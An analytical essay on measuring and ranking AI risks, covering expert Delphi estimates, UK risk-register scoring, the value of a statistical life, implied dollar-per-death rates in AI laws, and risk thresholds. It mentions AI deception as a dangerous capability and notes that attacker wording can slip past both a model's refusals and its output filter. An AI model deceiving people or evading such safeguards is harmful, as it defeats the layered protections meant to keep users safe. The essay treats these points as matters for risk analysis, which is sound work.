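| Democratic norms | Systematic voter suppression | Breakdown of institutions and authoritarian takeover | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |
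| Privacy | Breach affecting up to 1 million people | Breach affecting more than 1 million people, or a collapse of privacy across society | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |
| Differential treatment | Widespread or institutionalised discrimination | Systemic oppression or apartheid-like conditions | Systemic oppression on a global scale |

This scale lets experts rate a surveillance state without putting a price on it, but it treats all harms at the same level as equally bad. In 2017 hackers took the personal data of about 147 million people from Equifax, an American credit bureau. The breach would count as "severe" on this scale, the same level as a disaster that kills 500,000 people.

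The levels are ordered but have no fixed distance between them, so averages can mislead. A risk that is certain to reach level 3 has the same average as a risk with equal chances of level 1 and level 5, although the second has a 50% chance of catastrophe. The study's results show a milder version of this problem. Dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers both had an average severity of 3.49, but experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe and competition a 16.6% chance.

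### The UK's seven scores

Governments planning for emergencies often score each kind of harm separately. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) explains how British officials do this for the National Risk Register, a public list of emergencies that could seriously affect the country. For each emergency, they write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which leaves out very unlikely extremes. They then score the scenario from 0 to 5 on human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations.

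The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) scores 41 to 200 deaths as a 3, and more than 1,000 deaths or an economic cost in the tens of billions of pounds as a 5 ("catastrophic"). "Catastrophic" therefore starts at about a thousand deaths in the register and a million in the study of AI risks, so readers can't compare the two labels.

Officials combine the seven scores into one before they place an emergency on the public matrix. The UK government's *National risk register of civil emergencies chapter 3 methodology* describes an older version that averaged five scores. An average over seven dimensions would give only 0.7 to an emergency that scored 5 on one and 0 on the rest. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) says that the most severe consequences drive the overall impact, which suggests a score much closer to 5. This keeps low scores on other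 dimensions from hiding a severe harm on one, but an emergency that is catastrophic in one way can look as bad as one that is catastrophic in all seven. The 2026 edition raised a failure of the water supply to the top score because officials found that it would disrupt essential services much more than they had expected.

Publishing every score would preserve more information. Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology* has participants vote separately on each category of impact, using a scale from limited to catastrophic. But if one emergency scores 5 for the economy and 1 for the environment, and another scores 3 and 4, someone still has to decide how much each category matters in order to rank them.

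None of the seven British dimensions directly covers democracy, privacy or civil rights. Officials would have to score an authoritarian takeover through effects such as public outrage, which frightened people may not express. Officials record the effects on vulnerable groups in words, separately from the scores. The 2026 register does have a new entry on interference in democracy. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the entry covers attacks on election systems, intimidation of voters and candidates, leaks of hacked information and the deterioration of online information.

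The UK government leaves gradual harms, including disinformation and the effects of AI, off the matrix and covers them in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*. Officials think that estimates of probability and impact work less well for long-lasting problems, so they use workshops and scenarios instead. When asked about adding loss-of-control scenarios to the register, a minister pointed to this treatment of AI in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026). Scenarios can help officials plan for changes that have no clear start. But loss of control might also happen suddenly, and officials can't rank it against a flood or a pandemic without a likelihood and a score.

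### What the 272 experts estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. It recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The 24 risks it covered came from a catalogue that had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

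For each risk, they divided 100 points among the five severity levels according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. If an outcome involved several areas of harm, they had to use the highest level. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue what they already do but add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

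| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Deliberate use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power and unfair distribution of benefits | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5%–10% |

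These five had the highest average severity under business as usual. In that scenario, experts put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, their estimates stayed above 5% for every risk and above 10% for five: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

The experts also rated AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility for acting to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the research team, concludes that voluntary action by developers won't be enough. A developer that slows down to improve safety bears the disadvantages itself but shares the benefits with everyone else.

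### How much the 10% figures can support

The researchers describe 10% as a reference level for comparing the risks, and caution that small changes to the scale could move some risks across it. False information is one of the five most severe risks, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 8.9% to 18.1%, so sampling error might have put it above 10%. The figures are means, which a few very high answers can raise, and the experts disagreed most about the most extreme outcomes.

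The instruction to use the highest level reached in any area also raises the probability that experts give for catastrophe. An expert who thought a risk had an independent 1% chance of reaching level 5 in each of the ten areas would put its chance of reaching level 5 in at least one of them at about 9.6%.

The researchers acknowledge that a given level may not be equally severe in every area. Their top level equates a loss of $100 billion with a million deaths, which values each death at $100,000. It also describes a loss of $100 billion or more as "economic collapse", although $100 billion is only about a thousandth of the world's annual output. An expert who applied the dollar threshold would therefore call many more outcomes catastrophic than one who relied on the phrase "economic collapse". The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already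 cause more damage than that each year, so experts could have treated catastrophe from those risks as nearly certain. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion belongs to no level.

At the other extreme, the researchers suggest that authoritarian lock-in may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The scale has no level above catastrophic, so it can't show the difference. The count of 18 risks may therefore include both losses that a rich country could absorb and outcomes from which humanity might never recover.

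Experts may also have had different harms in mind. The centralisation of power category covers an unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as lock-in, so its 18% chance of catastrophe is not the chance of lock-in alone. One expert might have imagined a permanent dictatorship and another $100 billion in losses. A follow-up survey could ask which area of harm each expert had in mind, to show how much of the 18% refers to dictatorship.

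The scale didn't fit AI welfare, because none of its ten areas includes harm to AI systems. The researchers told experts to adapt the levels for human and civil rights, but several experts said their ratings reflected confusion about the question. The researchers left these ratings out of the main charts and warned that low scores didn't mean experts considered the subject unimportant. They still included AI welfare in their headline total of 24 risks, so the finding that every risk has more than a 5% chance of catastrophe is better supported for the other 23.

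The choice of experts probably raised the estimates as well. They specialised in AI risk, some had volunteered, and they judged the areas they worked on. The researchers compared the results with those of forecasting tournaments, where estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Those forecasts were for a catastrophe that killed at least 800 million people, so the lower numbers don't show that the experts were wrong.

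The difference between the two scenarios is more informative than the 10% line, because the same experts used the same scale for both. They expected mitigations to help, but the researchers didn't specify any policies, so the experts may have imagined different ones. The risks with the largest reductions may be easier to control, or may have started with higher figures that had more room to fall. The study supports the claim that these experts see a substantial chance of some very large harm from many kinds of AI risk by 2030, but it doesn't establish how likely a million deaths or a permanent dictatorship is.

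### Do countable harms push the others out of view?

One objection to such scales is that people remember the numbers and forget the rest. The study's abstract illustrates "catastrophic" only with a million deaths and $100 billion, although seven of the ten descriptions at that level have no number. The researchers also suspect that some experts focused on financial harm because it was easier to quantify.

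Answers to another of the study's questions give some support to the objection. The researchers asked all the experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most, without using the severity scale. Overreliance on AI came eighth, compared with twentieth by severity. Large-scale disinformation and the loss of a shared view of reality were both among the top five concerns, but neither was among the five most severe risks. The scale may have missed part of what worried the experts, or, as the researchers also suggest, they may have worried more about risks outside their own field.

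News reports can present a broad score as a death toll. Infosecurity Magazine explained the "moderate" rating of a cyberattack on British data centres as up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds. It reported the same rating for an attack on police systems, which might mainly compromise investigations and cut off access to intelligence. Such disruption could produce a combined score of 3 even if no one expected 200 deaths.

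Defenders of measurement reply that people ignore unmeasured harms. A survey that counted only deaths would have missed surveillance states and the collapse of democracy, while the Delphi scale at least made experts consider them.

The reply goes too far when applied to privacy violations and discrimination. Many countries have laws against both, and a court can find that an employer treated an applicant unfairly without estimating how much discrimination there is nationwide. The reply is more persuasive for authoritarian lock-in and loss of control, since after either happened there might be no independent court left to appeal to. People have to judge these dangers in advance, so even a rough scale or an imperfect stand-in event is more useful than leaving them out.

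## Comparing lives with money

Suppose a government can afford to remove only one of two risks. The first is a 1% chance of a disaster that kills 10,000 people, and the second is a 5% chance of $20 billion in damage. The expected harm is 100 deaths from the first and $1 billion from the second, so the choice depends on how many dollars of damage are as bad as one death.

| Dollars per death | Value of 100 expected deaths | Larger risk |
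|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $100 million | Damage |
| $5 million | $500 million | Damage |
| $10 million | $1 billion | Equal |
| $20 million | $2 billion | Deaths |

The ranking reverses when a death is valued at $10 million, which is $1 billion in expected damage divided by 100 expected deaths. American agencies use figures close to this, so officials who agreed about both risks could still disagree about which to remove. Many comparisons are less sensitive to the exact value. If the disaster would kill a million people instead of 10,000, the ranking would reverse at $100,000 per death, and hardly anyone would choose to prevent the damage instead of the deaths.

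### The value of a statistical life

Governments usually convert between lives and money using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people give up for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one death prevented. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million.

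value of a statistical life = payment ÷ reduction in risk = $100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million

The people in the example decide only how much a little extra safety is worth to them, without putting a price on their own lives or anyone else's.

Economists make most estimates by comparing wages in dangerous jobs with wages in safer ones, using statistics to allow for differences in education, industry and working conditions. If a job carries an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,000 more, the workers who take it are accepting $10 million per expected death. The figure is too low if workers underestimate the danger, or if dangerous jobs attract people who mind danger less than most. Some economists instead ask people in surveys what they would pay for safety, but the answers may hardly change with the size of the risk, as in the surveys about birds.

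The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) values a statistical life at $7.4 million in 2006 prices, or about $11.5 million in 2024 prices when adjusted only for inflation. The Department of Transportation uses $13.7 million in 2024 prices. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, describes the usual range as "on the order of $10 million or more". The 1% chance of 10,000 deaths is therefore only 15% to 37% larger than the other risk at the start of this section, depending on which agency's figure is used.

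Legal writers have disagreed about whether to value each life at less money when a disaster is extremely unlikely. The American judge Richard Posner used only $50,000 per life when he considered the chance of a particle accelerator destroying the planet, because the probability was so small. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article about legal attempts to stop such machines, objects that a life doesn't lose value when the threat to it becomes less likely. It returns to $5 million per life, which raises the loss for 6 billion deaths from $300 trillion to $30 quadrillion.

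The objection is sound for small risks. Someone who would pay $100 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 should pay about $1 to remove a risk of 1 in 10 million, since both payments imply $10 million per death. Many people would ignore the smaller risk, but probably more because tiny numbers are hard to think about than because of how much they value their lives.

The rate does change when the risk to each person is large.

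| Risk removed | Payment at $10 million per death |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 |
| 1% | $100,000 |
| 50% | $5 million |

Most Americans could find $100, but very few could pay $5 million, however much they wanted to live. Payments for safety therefore stop growing in proportion to the risk once they take up much of a person's wealth. The compensation people demand for taking a risk can instead grow faster than the risk. A worker might accept $100 for an extra 1 in 100,000 risk of death, but almost nobody would accept $10 million for certain death. Most of the people exposed to AI's risks haven't agreed to them, so it may be better to ask what compensation they would accept than what they could pay to avoid the risks.

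Wage studies are even harder to apply to the death of a large share of humanity, because they deal with a worker's risk of dying while everyone else survives and the economy carries on. If most people died, the survivors' money would buy much less, because most of the doctors, farmers and engineers whose work it pays for would be gone. The studies also measure mainly what workers would pay to avoid their own deaths, which leaves out the loss of a whole society and of any future generations.

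*The Black Hole Case* tries to include future people by valuing each year of life at $129,000. With a constant population of 6 billion, that adds $774 trillion to the cost of extinction for every year humanity could have survived. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years, the total is about $8 × 10²³, and lowering the probability of extinction by one in a billion billion would be worth almost $800,000. The $8 × 10²³ figure doesn't help set a budget, because it would justify almost any precaution and nobody could pay it.

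### How much to spend against extinction from AI

Jones, an economist at Stanford, has made the main attempt to apply the value of a statistical life to existential risk from AI. He leaves out future generations and asks how much people alive today should pay, for their own sake, to lower a one-time risk that AI kills everyone.

At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's US output per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, this is $5,000 a year, or about 6% of gross domestic product (GDP). That is the most it would be worth paying for a programme certain to remove the whole risk. Jones compares this with COVID-19, when the United States faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and lost about 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity. He admits that the analogy has many limitations and that there is little reason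 to think 4% was the right amount.

A real programme would remove only part of the risk, so Jones's model also includes assumptions about how much the spending would reduce it. His March 2025 draft uses the values below. He then ran 10 million simulations, drawing values at random from the ranges in the last column.

| Assumption | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0%–2% |
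| Share of the risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0%–100% |
| Share of that removable risk eliminated by spending one full year's GDP | 50% | 0%–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million–$15 million |
| Time before the danger arrives | 10 years | 5–20 years |

With the baseline values in the draft, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Halving the baseline risk reduces the amount to 8.3%. If people also value a future generation the same size as today's population, with each new life worth twice the remaining life of an average American, it rises to 29.5%. Across the simulations, the average was 8.1% of GDP. The best amount was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones kept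 the main conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases considered.

These recommendations don't fit the draft's own value of life. At baseline, spending a full year's GDP would cost about $85,000 per person and reduce risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000. Even the first dollars spent, which are the most effective in the model, return only about 40 cents each, so on these assumptions the right amount to spend would be zero.

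The discrepancy appears to come from the units. The model measures the value of a life in years of consumption, and spending as a share of income over ten years, but it counts only one year of that spending as a cost. This has the same effect as valuing each life at $100 million. If all ten years are counted, spending is worthwhile only when the baseline risk is above about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the median answer to two of the three questions in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the best amount to spend is about 8% of GDP a year.

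This problem doesn't affect Jones's simpler calculation of up to 6% of GDP a year, or his general point that current lives alone can justify a large budget. But the corrected model depends much more on the probability. A government that put the risk at 1% would spend nothing and one that put it at 5% would spend trillions of dollars, which is the kind of case that worries Narayanan and Kapoor.

The estimate also depends on how much safety a dollar buys. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about Jones's paper, feared that spending $100 billion a year might make things worse, since people in the field already accuse one another of increasing the danger. But the first few billion dollars might instead pay for cheap and very effective precautions, in which case some spending would be worthwhile even at a 1% risk. Jones's curve can't show this, because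 its assumption about the effect of spending a whole year's GDP also determines what the first billion achieves.

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner calculate a higher figure in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), where society should give up at least 10% of its consumption every year even if the risk is as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun believes. But their calculation assumes that the payment guarantees a safe and extremely prosperous future. The result is therefore a limit on what complete safety would be worth, and it doesn't show how much to spend on research that might fail.

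All of these calculations take the probability of catastrophe from other sources. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticises such work for assuming that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people, without considering what incentives it might have to help them. Putting a money value on lives can't show whether such an AI would harm or help people.

In earlier work, Jones asked how much risk people should accept in return for AI's benefits. He supposed that AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carry a one-time chance of killing everyone. Jones (2025) summarised the results in slides.

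| What AI offers | How quickly extra consumption loses value | Largest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Faster growth | Slowly | 33% |
| Faster growth | Quickly | 2% or less |
| Faster growth and half the death rate | Very quickly | 25% |

Here "slowly" means that doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount to their well-being however rich they are. If extra consumption loses value faster than that, people who already live well gain little from becoming much richer and would rather live longer to enjoy what they have. The acceptable risk then falls to 2% or less. It rises again if AI also cures diseases, because people are then weighing one risk of death against another. Someone who would otherwise die of cancer may reasonably accept some risk of dying because of AI.

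This avoids the need for an exchange rate, but it treats a death from cancer and a death in human extinction as equally bad. Anyone who agrees with Parfit that extinction is much worse than the deaths it includes should accept only a far smaller risk than 25%.

### Exchange rates hidden in definitions

Many definitions of catastrophe give a number of deaths and a sum of money, and count an event if it reaches either. Dividing the money by the deaths gives the implied exchange rate. In an early example, Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković say in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of economic loss would count as a global catastrophe, which comes to $1 million per death.

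Three American states define catastrophic risk in nearly identical terms in their laws on the most advanced AI models. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the same definition for New York's amended RAISE Act, and adds that the harm must come from a single incident. The model must also have done one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with certain weapons.

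Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition "virtually identical" to those of the other two states, and reports that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's amended law. All three definitions give a size and a unit of harm but no probability, so a developer has to decide how likely a harm must be before the risk is "material".

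OpenAI sets its threshold much higher. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The current version dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was on the way, but in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, OpenAI was still assessing its newest model under the existing framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the new laws, also uses "severe harm" to define the risks it covers.

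The table adds the Delphi study of 272 experts and Righetti's estimate for AI-assisted epidemics. The last column applies each rate to the 1% chance of 10,000 deaths and the 5% chance of $20 billion in damage.

| Source | People | Money | Dollars per person | Larger risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, "catastrophic" | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 | Damage |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million deaths | $10 trillion | $1 million | Damage |
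| Righetti | 12,000 expected deaths | About $100 billion | About $8 million | Damage |
| SB 53, RAISE Act (as amended) and SB 315 | 50 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million | Deaths |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions | About $100 million | Deaths |

The rates differ by a factor of 1,000. OpenAI's rate of $100 million is the least certain because it is based on the assumption that OpenAI's definition starts at 2,000 people and $200 billion. With 9,000 people and $200 billion, the rate would be about $22 million. Righetti read the financial threshold as $100 billion, which would give a rate of $50 million with 2,000 people.

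The columns also combine different quantities. The state laws count damage to property, which may leave out lost sales, while OpenAI counts economic damage of any kind. The laws and OpenAI's framework also count serious injuries along with deaths. The US Department of Transportation values an injury it classes as "serious" at about a tenth of a death, so 50 such injuries would be worth roughly $70 million by its figures, whereas the state laws list 50 serious injuries alongside $1 billion in property damage.

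The implied rate can vary within one scale. The Delphi study's "substantial" level starts at one casualty or $1 million. If "severe" starts where "substantial" ends, at about 100 casualties or $100 million, the rate is $1 million per casualty at the start of both levels. At the "catastrophic" level, it falls to $100,000 per death. The change probably comes from choosing round numbers for each column separately, since nobody on the research team has argued that a life is worth less in a larger disaster.

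### What "or" does and doesn't imply

A law can cover two harms without treating them as equally bad. Many American states require drivers to report any crash that injures someone or causes more than a certain amount of damage, often about $1,000. This doesn't imply that these states value an injury at $1,000. Their legislators wanted to know about both kinds of crash, and for each they chose a threshold that seemed serious enough to require a report.

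The history of the AI laws supports the same reading. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people and the same $1 billion, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* gives nearly the same figures for New York's bill before its amendment, when it used the term "critical harm". The implied rate was then $10 million per person, and it doubled when legislators in both states halved the number of people. That change made the laws cover smaller disasters, and it is little evidence that legislators had come to value lives twice as highly.

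The dollar value a scale places on a life matters much more when someone uses the scale to rank or combine risks. The Delphi study's experts spread their probability for each risk across the severity levels, so a 10% chance of $100 billion in losses and a 10% chance of a million deaths both counted as a 10% chance of catastrophe. The study then averaged their answers. Such an average depends on the two harms being about equally bad, but at $10 million per life the deaths would be 100 times worse.

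Righetti converts deaths to dollars to argue that the AI capabilities he studied would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But his $100 billion figure is a yearly average, while OpenAI's definition describes the harm itself. The average epidemic in his model would exceed the definition's threshold of thousands of deaths without any conversion to dollars.

### Whether lives and money can be compared at all

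Some philosophers think it is a mistake to search for the right rate. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz calls two options incommensurable if neither is better and they aren't equally good. His test is to improve one option. If it still isn't better than the other, the two weren't equal.

Suppose an official can't decide which is worse, the 1% chance of 10,000 deaths or the 5% chance of $20 billion in damage. If the two risks were equal, raising the damage to $20.1 billion would make the financial risk worse. The official would probably still be undecided, so by Raz's test the risks were not equal, and no exact exchange rate between lives and money describes the official's values.

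Raz also thinks that refusing some trades is part of valuing certain things properly. Someone willing to sell a friendship for the right price doesn't understand friendship. A government might likewise show respect for its citizens by refusing to treat any profit as large enough to outweigh their deaths.

One objection to Raz's test is that the official may be unsure of the rate. An official who thought that a death might be as bad as anything from $8 million to $14 million of damage would be undecided, and changing the damage by $100 million wouldn't settle the choice. The test therefore can't show whether the official is unsure or there is no rate, unless the official has thought hard about the rate and has nothing left to learn.

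Ruth Chang, another philosopher, argues that two things can be comparable even if they have no common unit of measurement. Nobody has a unit for artistic genius, but Mozart was plainly a better artist than a bad painter. Similarly, a million deaths are worse than $1,000 of damage, and the world's economic collapse is worse than a tiny increase in one person's risk of death. If lives and money were completely incomparable, these judgements would make no sense. For harder cases, Chang suggests that two options can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable although neither is better and they aren't equal.

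Ordinary people often object to comparing lives with money before they consider any numbers. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and several colleagues studied what they called taboo trade-offs. Participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs. Many were outraged if he chose the other needs. Even when he saved the boy, they thought worse of him if he had taken a long time to decide. When he had to choose between two sick children instead, they thought better of him for taking a long time.

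These reactions show that openly comparing lives with money draws disapproval, but not that the comparison is wrong. The hospital's other needs might include equipment that would save several patients. Participants may have objected partly because the story described the alternative as money rather than as patients who could be saved.

The reactions still matter for AI companies because they discourage candour. In the 1970s Ford compared the cost of safer fuel systems with the value of the deaths they would prevent, at $200,000 per death, and the analysis later became a symbol of corporate callousness. In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi tested how mock jurors respond to such analyses. The jurors tended to punish a company more heavily if it had weighed lives against costs, and using a higher value of life didn't protect it. An AI company that estimated how many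 deaths a release might cause would have reason to fear the same treatment, even if the estimate had led it to add safeguards.

Defenders of the comparison reply that anyone who sets a safety budget already trades money against lives. If a regulator decides that a rule that would prevent 20 deaths isn't worth its $300 million cost, it has valued preventing a death at less than $15 million. Regulators who refuse to name a figure still make this choice, but their inconsistencies are harder to notice. In the 1990s Tammy Tengs and John Graham examined 185 American life-saving measures and estimated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective ones would prevent about 60,000 more deaths a year.

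Leaving lives out of the calculation can also amount to valuing them at zero. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting two major air pollutants, saying the estimates were too uncertain, but it continued to count the costs to industry. A reader who looked only at the dollar totals would see those costs but not the value of the deaths prevented.

The reply about budgets is strong, but it proves less than its defenders sometimes claim. A regulator that rejects a rule shows a limit on what it would pay in one case, and it may have had other reasons, such as doubts about the evidence. Tengs and Graham's result doesn't require a price for life either, because they compared ways of preventing deaths with one another. An AI company could likewise rank its safeguards by expected deaths prevented per million dollars and fund the best ones first, and it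 would need a price for life only to decide when to stop.

A company can often decide whether to buy a safeguard using a range of dollar values per death. At any value from $1 million to $20 million, a $50 million safeguard is worth buying if it prevents 100 expected deaths, but not if it prevents two. If it prevents ten, it is worth buying only above $5 million per death, so the company has to defend a particular value. The ranking of the 1% chance of 10,000 deaths and the 5% chance of $20 billion in damage also depends on the value chosen, so an analyst should report the two harms separately and state that their ranking flips at $10 million per death.

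## Using the format to set limits on acceptable risk

A government can limit deaths without putting a dollar value on them. For example, it could decide that no AI release may add more than 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths. This limit is a risk threshold because it states both a likelihood and a severity.

### How a risk threshold works

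A company that follows such a limit estimates the risk of its plan and compares the estimate with the limit. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safeguards and estimates again, until the plan passes or the company abandons it.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on epidemics, the median expert's estimates imply that very capable LLMs would add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk, six times the limit. With safeguards on the models and screening of DNA orders, the increase would be 0.1 points, so the model could be released. A company that couldn't rely on governments to require DNA screening would have to find another safeguard or withhold the model.

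A threshold can trigger further review instead of settling the decision by itself. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company that exceeds one might have to notify its board or a regulator, which might be able to veto the release, or let outsiders test the model further. Many industries use two limits. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever it costs to reduce. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Critics call that phrase vague. If preventing a death is valued at $10 million, a $12 million measure that prevents one death is probably required and a $10 billion measure isn't, but people could argue about a $50 million one.

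### Limits on computing power and capability

Most existing limits on AI apply to something easier to measure than risk.

| | Compute threshold | Capability threshold | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Calculations used to train a model | What the model can do | Likelihood and severity of harm |
| Example | 10²⁵ operations | Significantly helps a science graduate make a biological weapon | Adds at most 0.2 points to the yearly chance of a large epidemic |
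| How to check it | Count the operations, or plan them in advance | Test the model | Estimate the risk |
| Main weakness | Some models need less computing to become dangerous | Danger also depends on attackers and defences | The estimate may be badly wrong |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. In a 2025 statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for AI companies, the chairs who led the drafting warned that this threshold was going out of date. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but by some estimates hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. Koessler and her co-authors would use compute only as a first filter, to choose which models to examine closely.

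A model's capabilities are a better guide to its danger, but the same ability does more harm when more people want to misuse it. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether an ability could cause great harm, not how likely it was to do so. A threshold set this way can be too strict if other obstacles would stop most attackers, or could be too loose if there are more attackers than the company assumes.

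They therefore want risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. Someone chooses an acceptable risk, models how AI could lead to the harm, and then finds the capability level at which the estimated risk reaches that limit.

Righetti's model of AI-assisted epidemics shows how a limit on risk could be turned into a threshold for a laboratory trial. In his main scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a complex virus by 10 percentage points, and the yearly chance of an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths rises by 0.85 points. If the two increases are proportional, a limit of 0.2 points on the added yearly risk corresponds to a rise of about 2.4 points in the share of graduates who can make the virus. Researchers could test for that rise, but among 100 people using AI they would expect only two or three extra successes, which could easily be due to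 luck. They would need a much larger trial, or a stricter threshold that allowed for this error.

### Limits in other industries

Koessler and colleagues collected limits from several industries.

| Activity | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear plants | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
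| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year, acceptable at 1 in a million |
| Dutch nuclear industry | 1,000 deaths | 1 in a billion a year |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion a year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

The acceptable risk of an accident with 1,000 deaths is 100,000 times higher for British transport than for Swiss installations. Scope may explain part of the difference, since a limit for a whole transport system should be looser than a limit for one tunnel. There is also no standard method for choosing limits. Most regulators seem to have copied them from other industries or countries, and some looked at the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving.

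Few regulators weighed harms against benefits systematically. Maritime regulators did so by working out how much benefit aviation produces for each death it causes, then applying the same ratio to ships. They measured benefit by company revenue. Koessler and her co-authors consider this a poor measure for AI because it may not reflect fundamental scientific advances.

Nobody can confirm a limit of one in a billion flight-hours by watching a single aircraft. Engineers instead calculate the risk from parts they can test. Suppose an aircraft has three separate control systems, any one of which is enough to land it, and each fails once in 1,000 hours. If the failures are independent, all three fail in the same hour with a probability of

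1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a billion

If a fire disabled all three once every million hours, the true risk would be about 1,000 times higher. Aircraft engineers can look for such shared causes because designs change slowly, fleets fly for millions of hours, and investigators examine crashes in detail.

AI companies also use several layers of protection. Suppose a model refuses dangerous requests, a filter checks its answers and staff monitor suspicious accounts, and each layer misses one harmful request in 100. If the layers fail independently, one request in a million gets past all three. But an attacker, unlike bad weather or a worn aircraft part, can learn from failures, and wording that gets past the model may also get past the filter. Even if each attempt had only a one-in-a-million chance of success, 10,000 attempts would give about a 1% chance of at least one success.

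In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD discussed the comparison with experts from nuclear power, aviation and AI. According to *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, their summary of the meeting, participants pointed out that advanced AI systems keep changing, have many uses and have a short record of incidents. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began discussing thresholds. Farmer proposed his limit line in 1967, when there was little operating experience. But early estimates of reactor risk varied enormously, so this history is a better argument for starting to develop limits than for trusting the first calculations.

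Strict limits can sometimes give a clear answer even when estimates are poor. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022, those figures come to about 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 20,000 a year. Extinction would kill everyone, so by these estimates each person's yearly risk of death from AI is at least that high.

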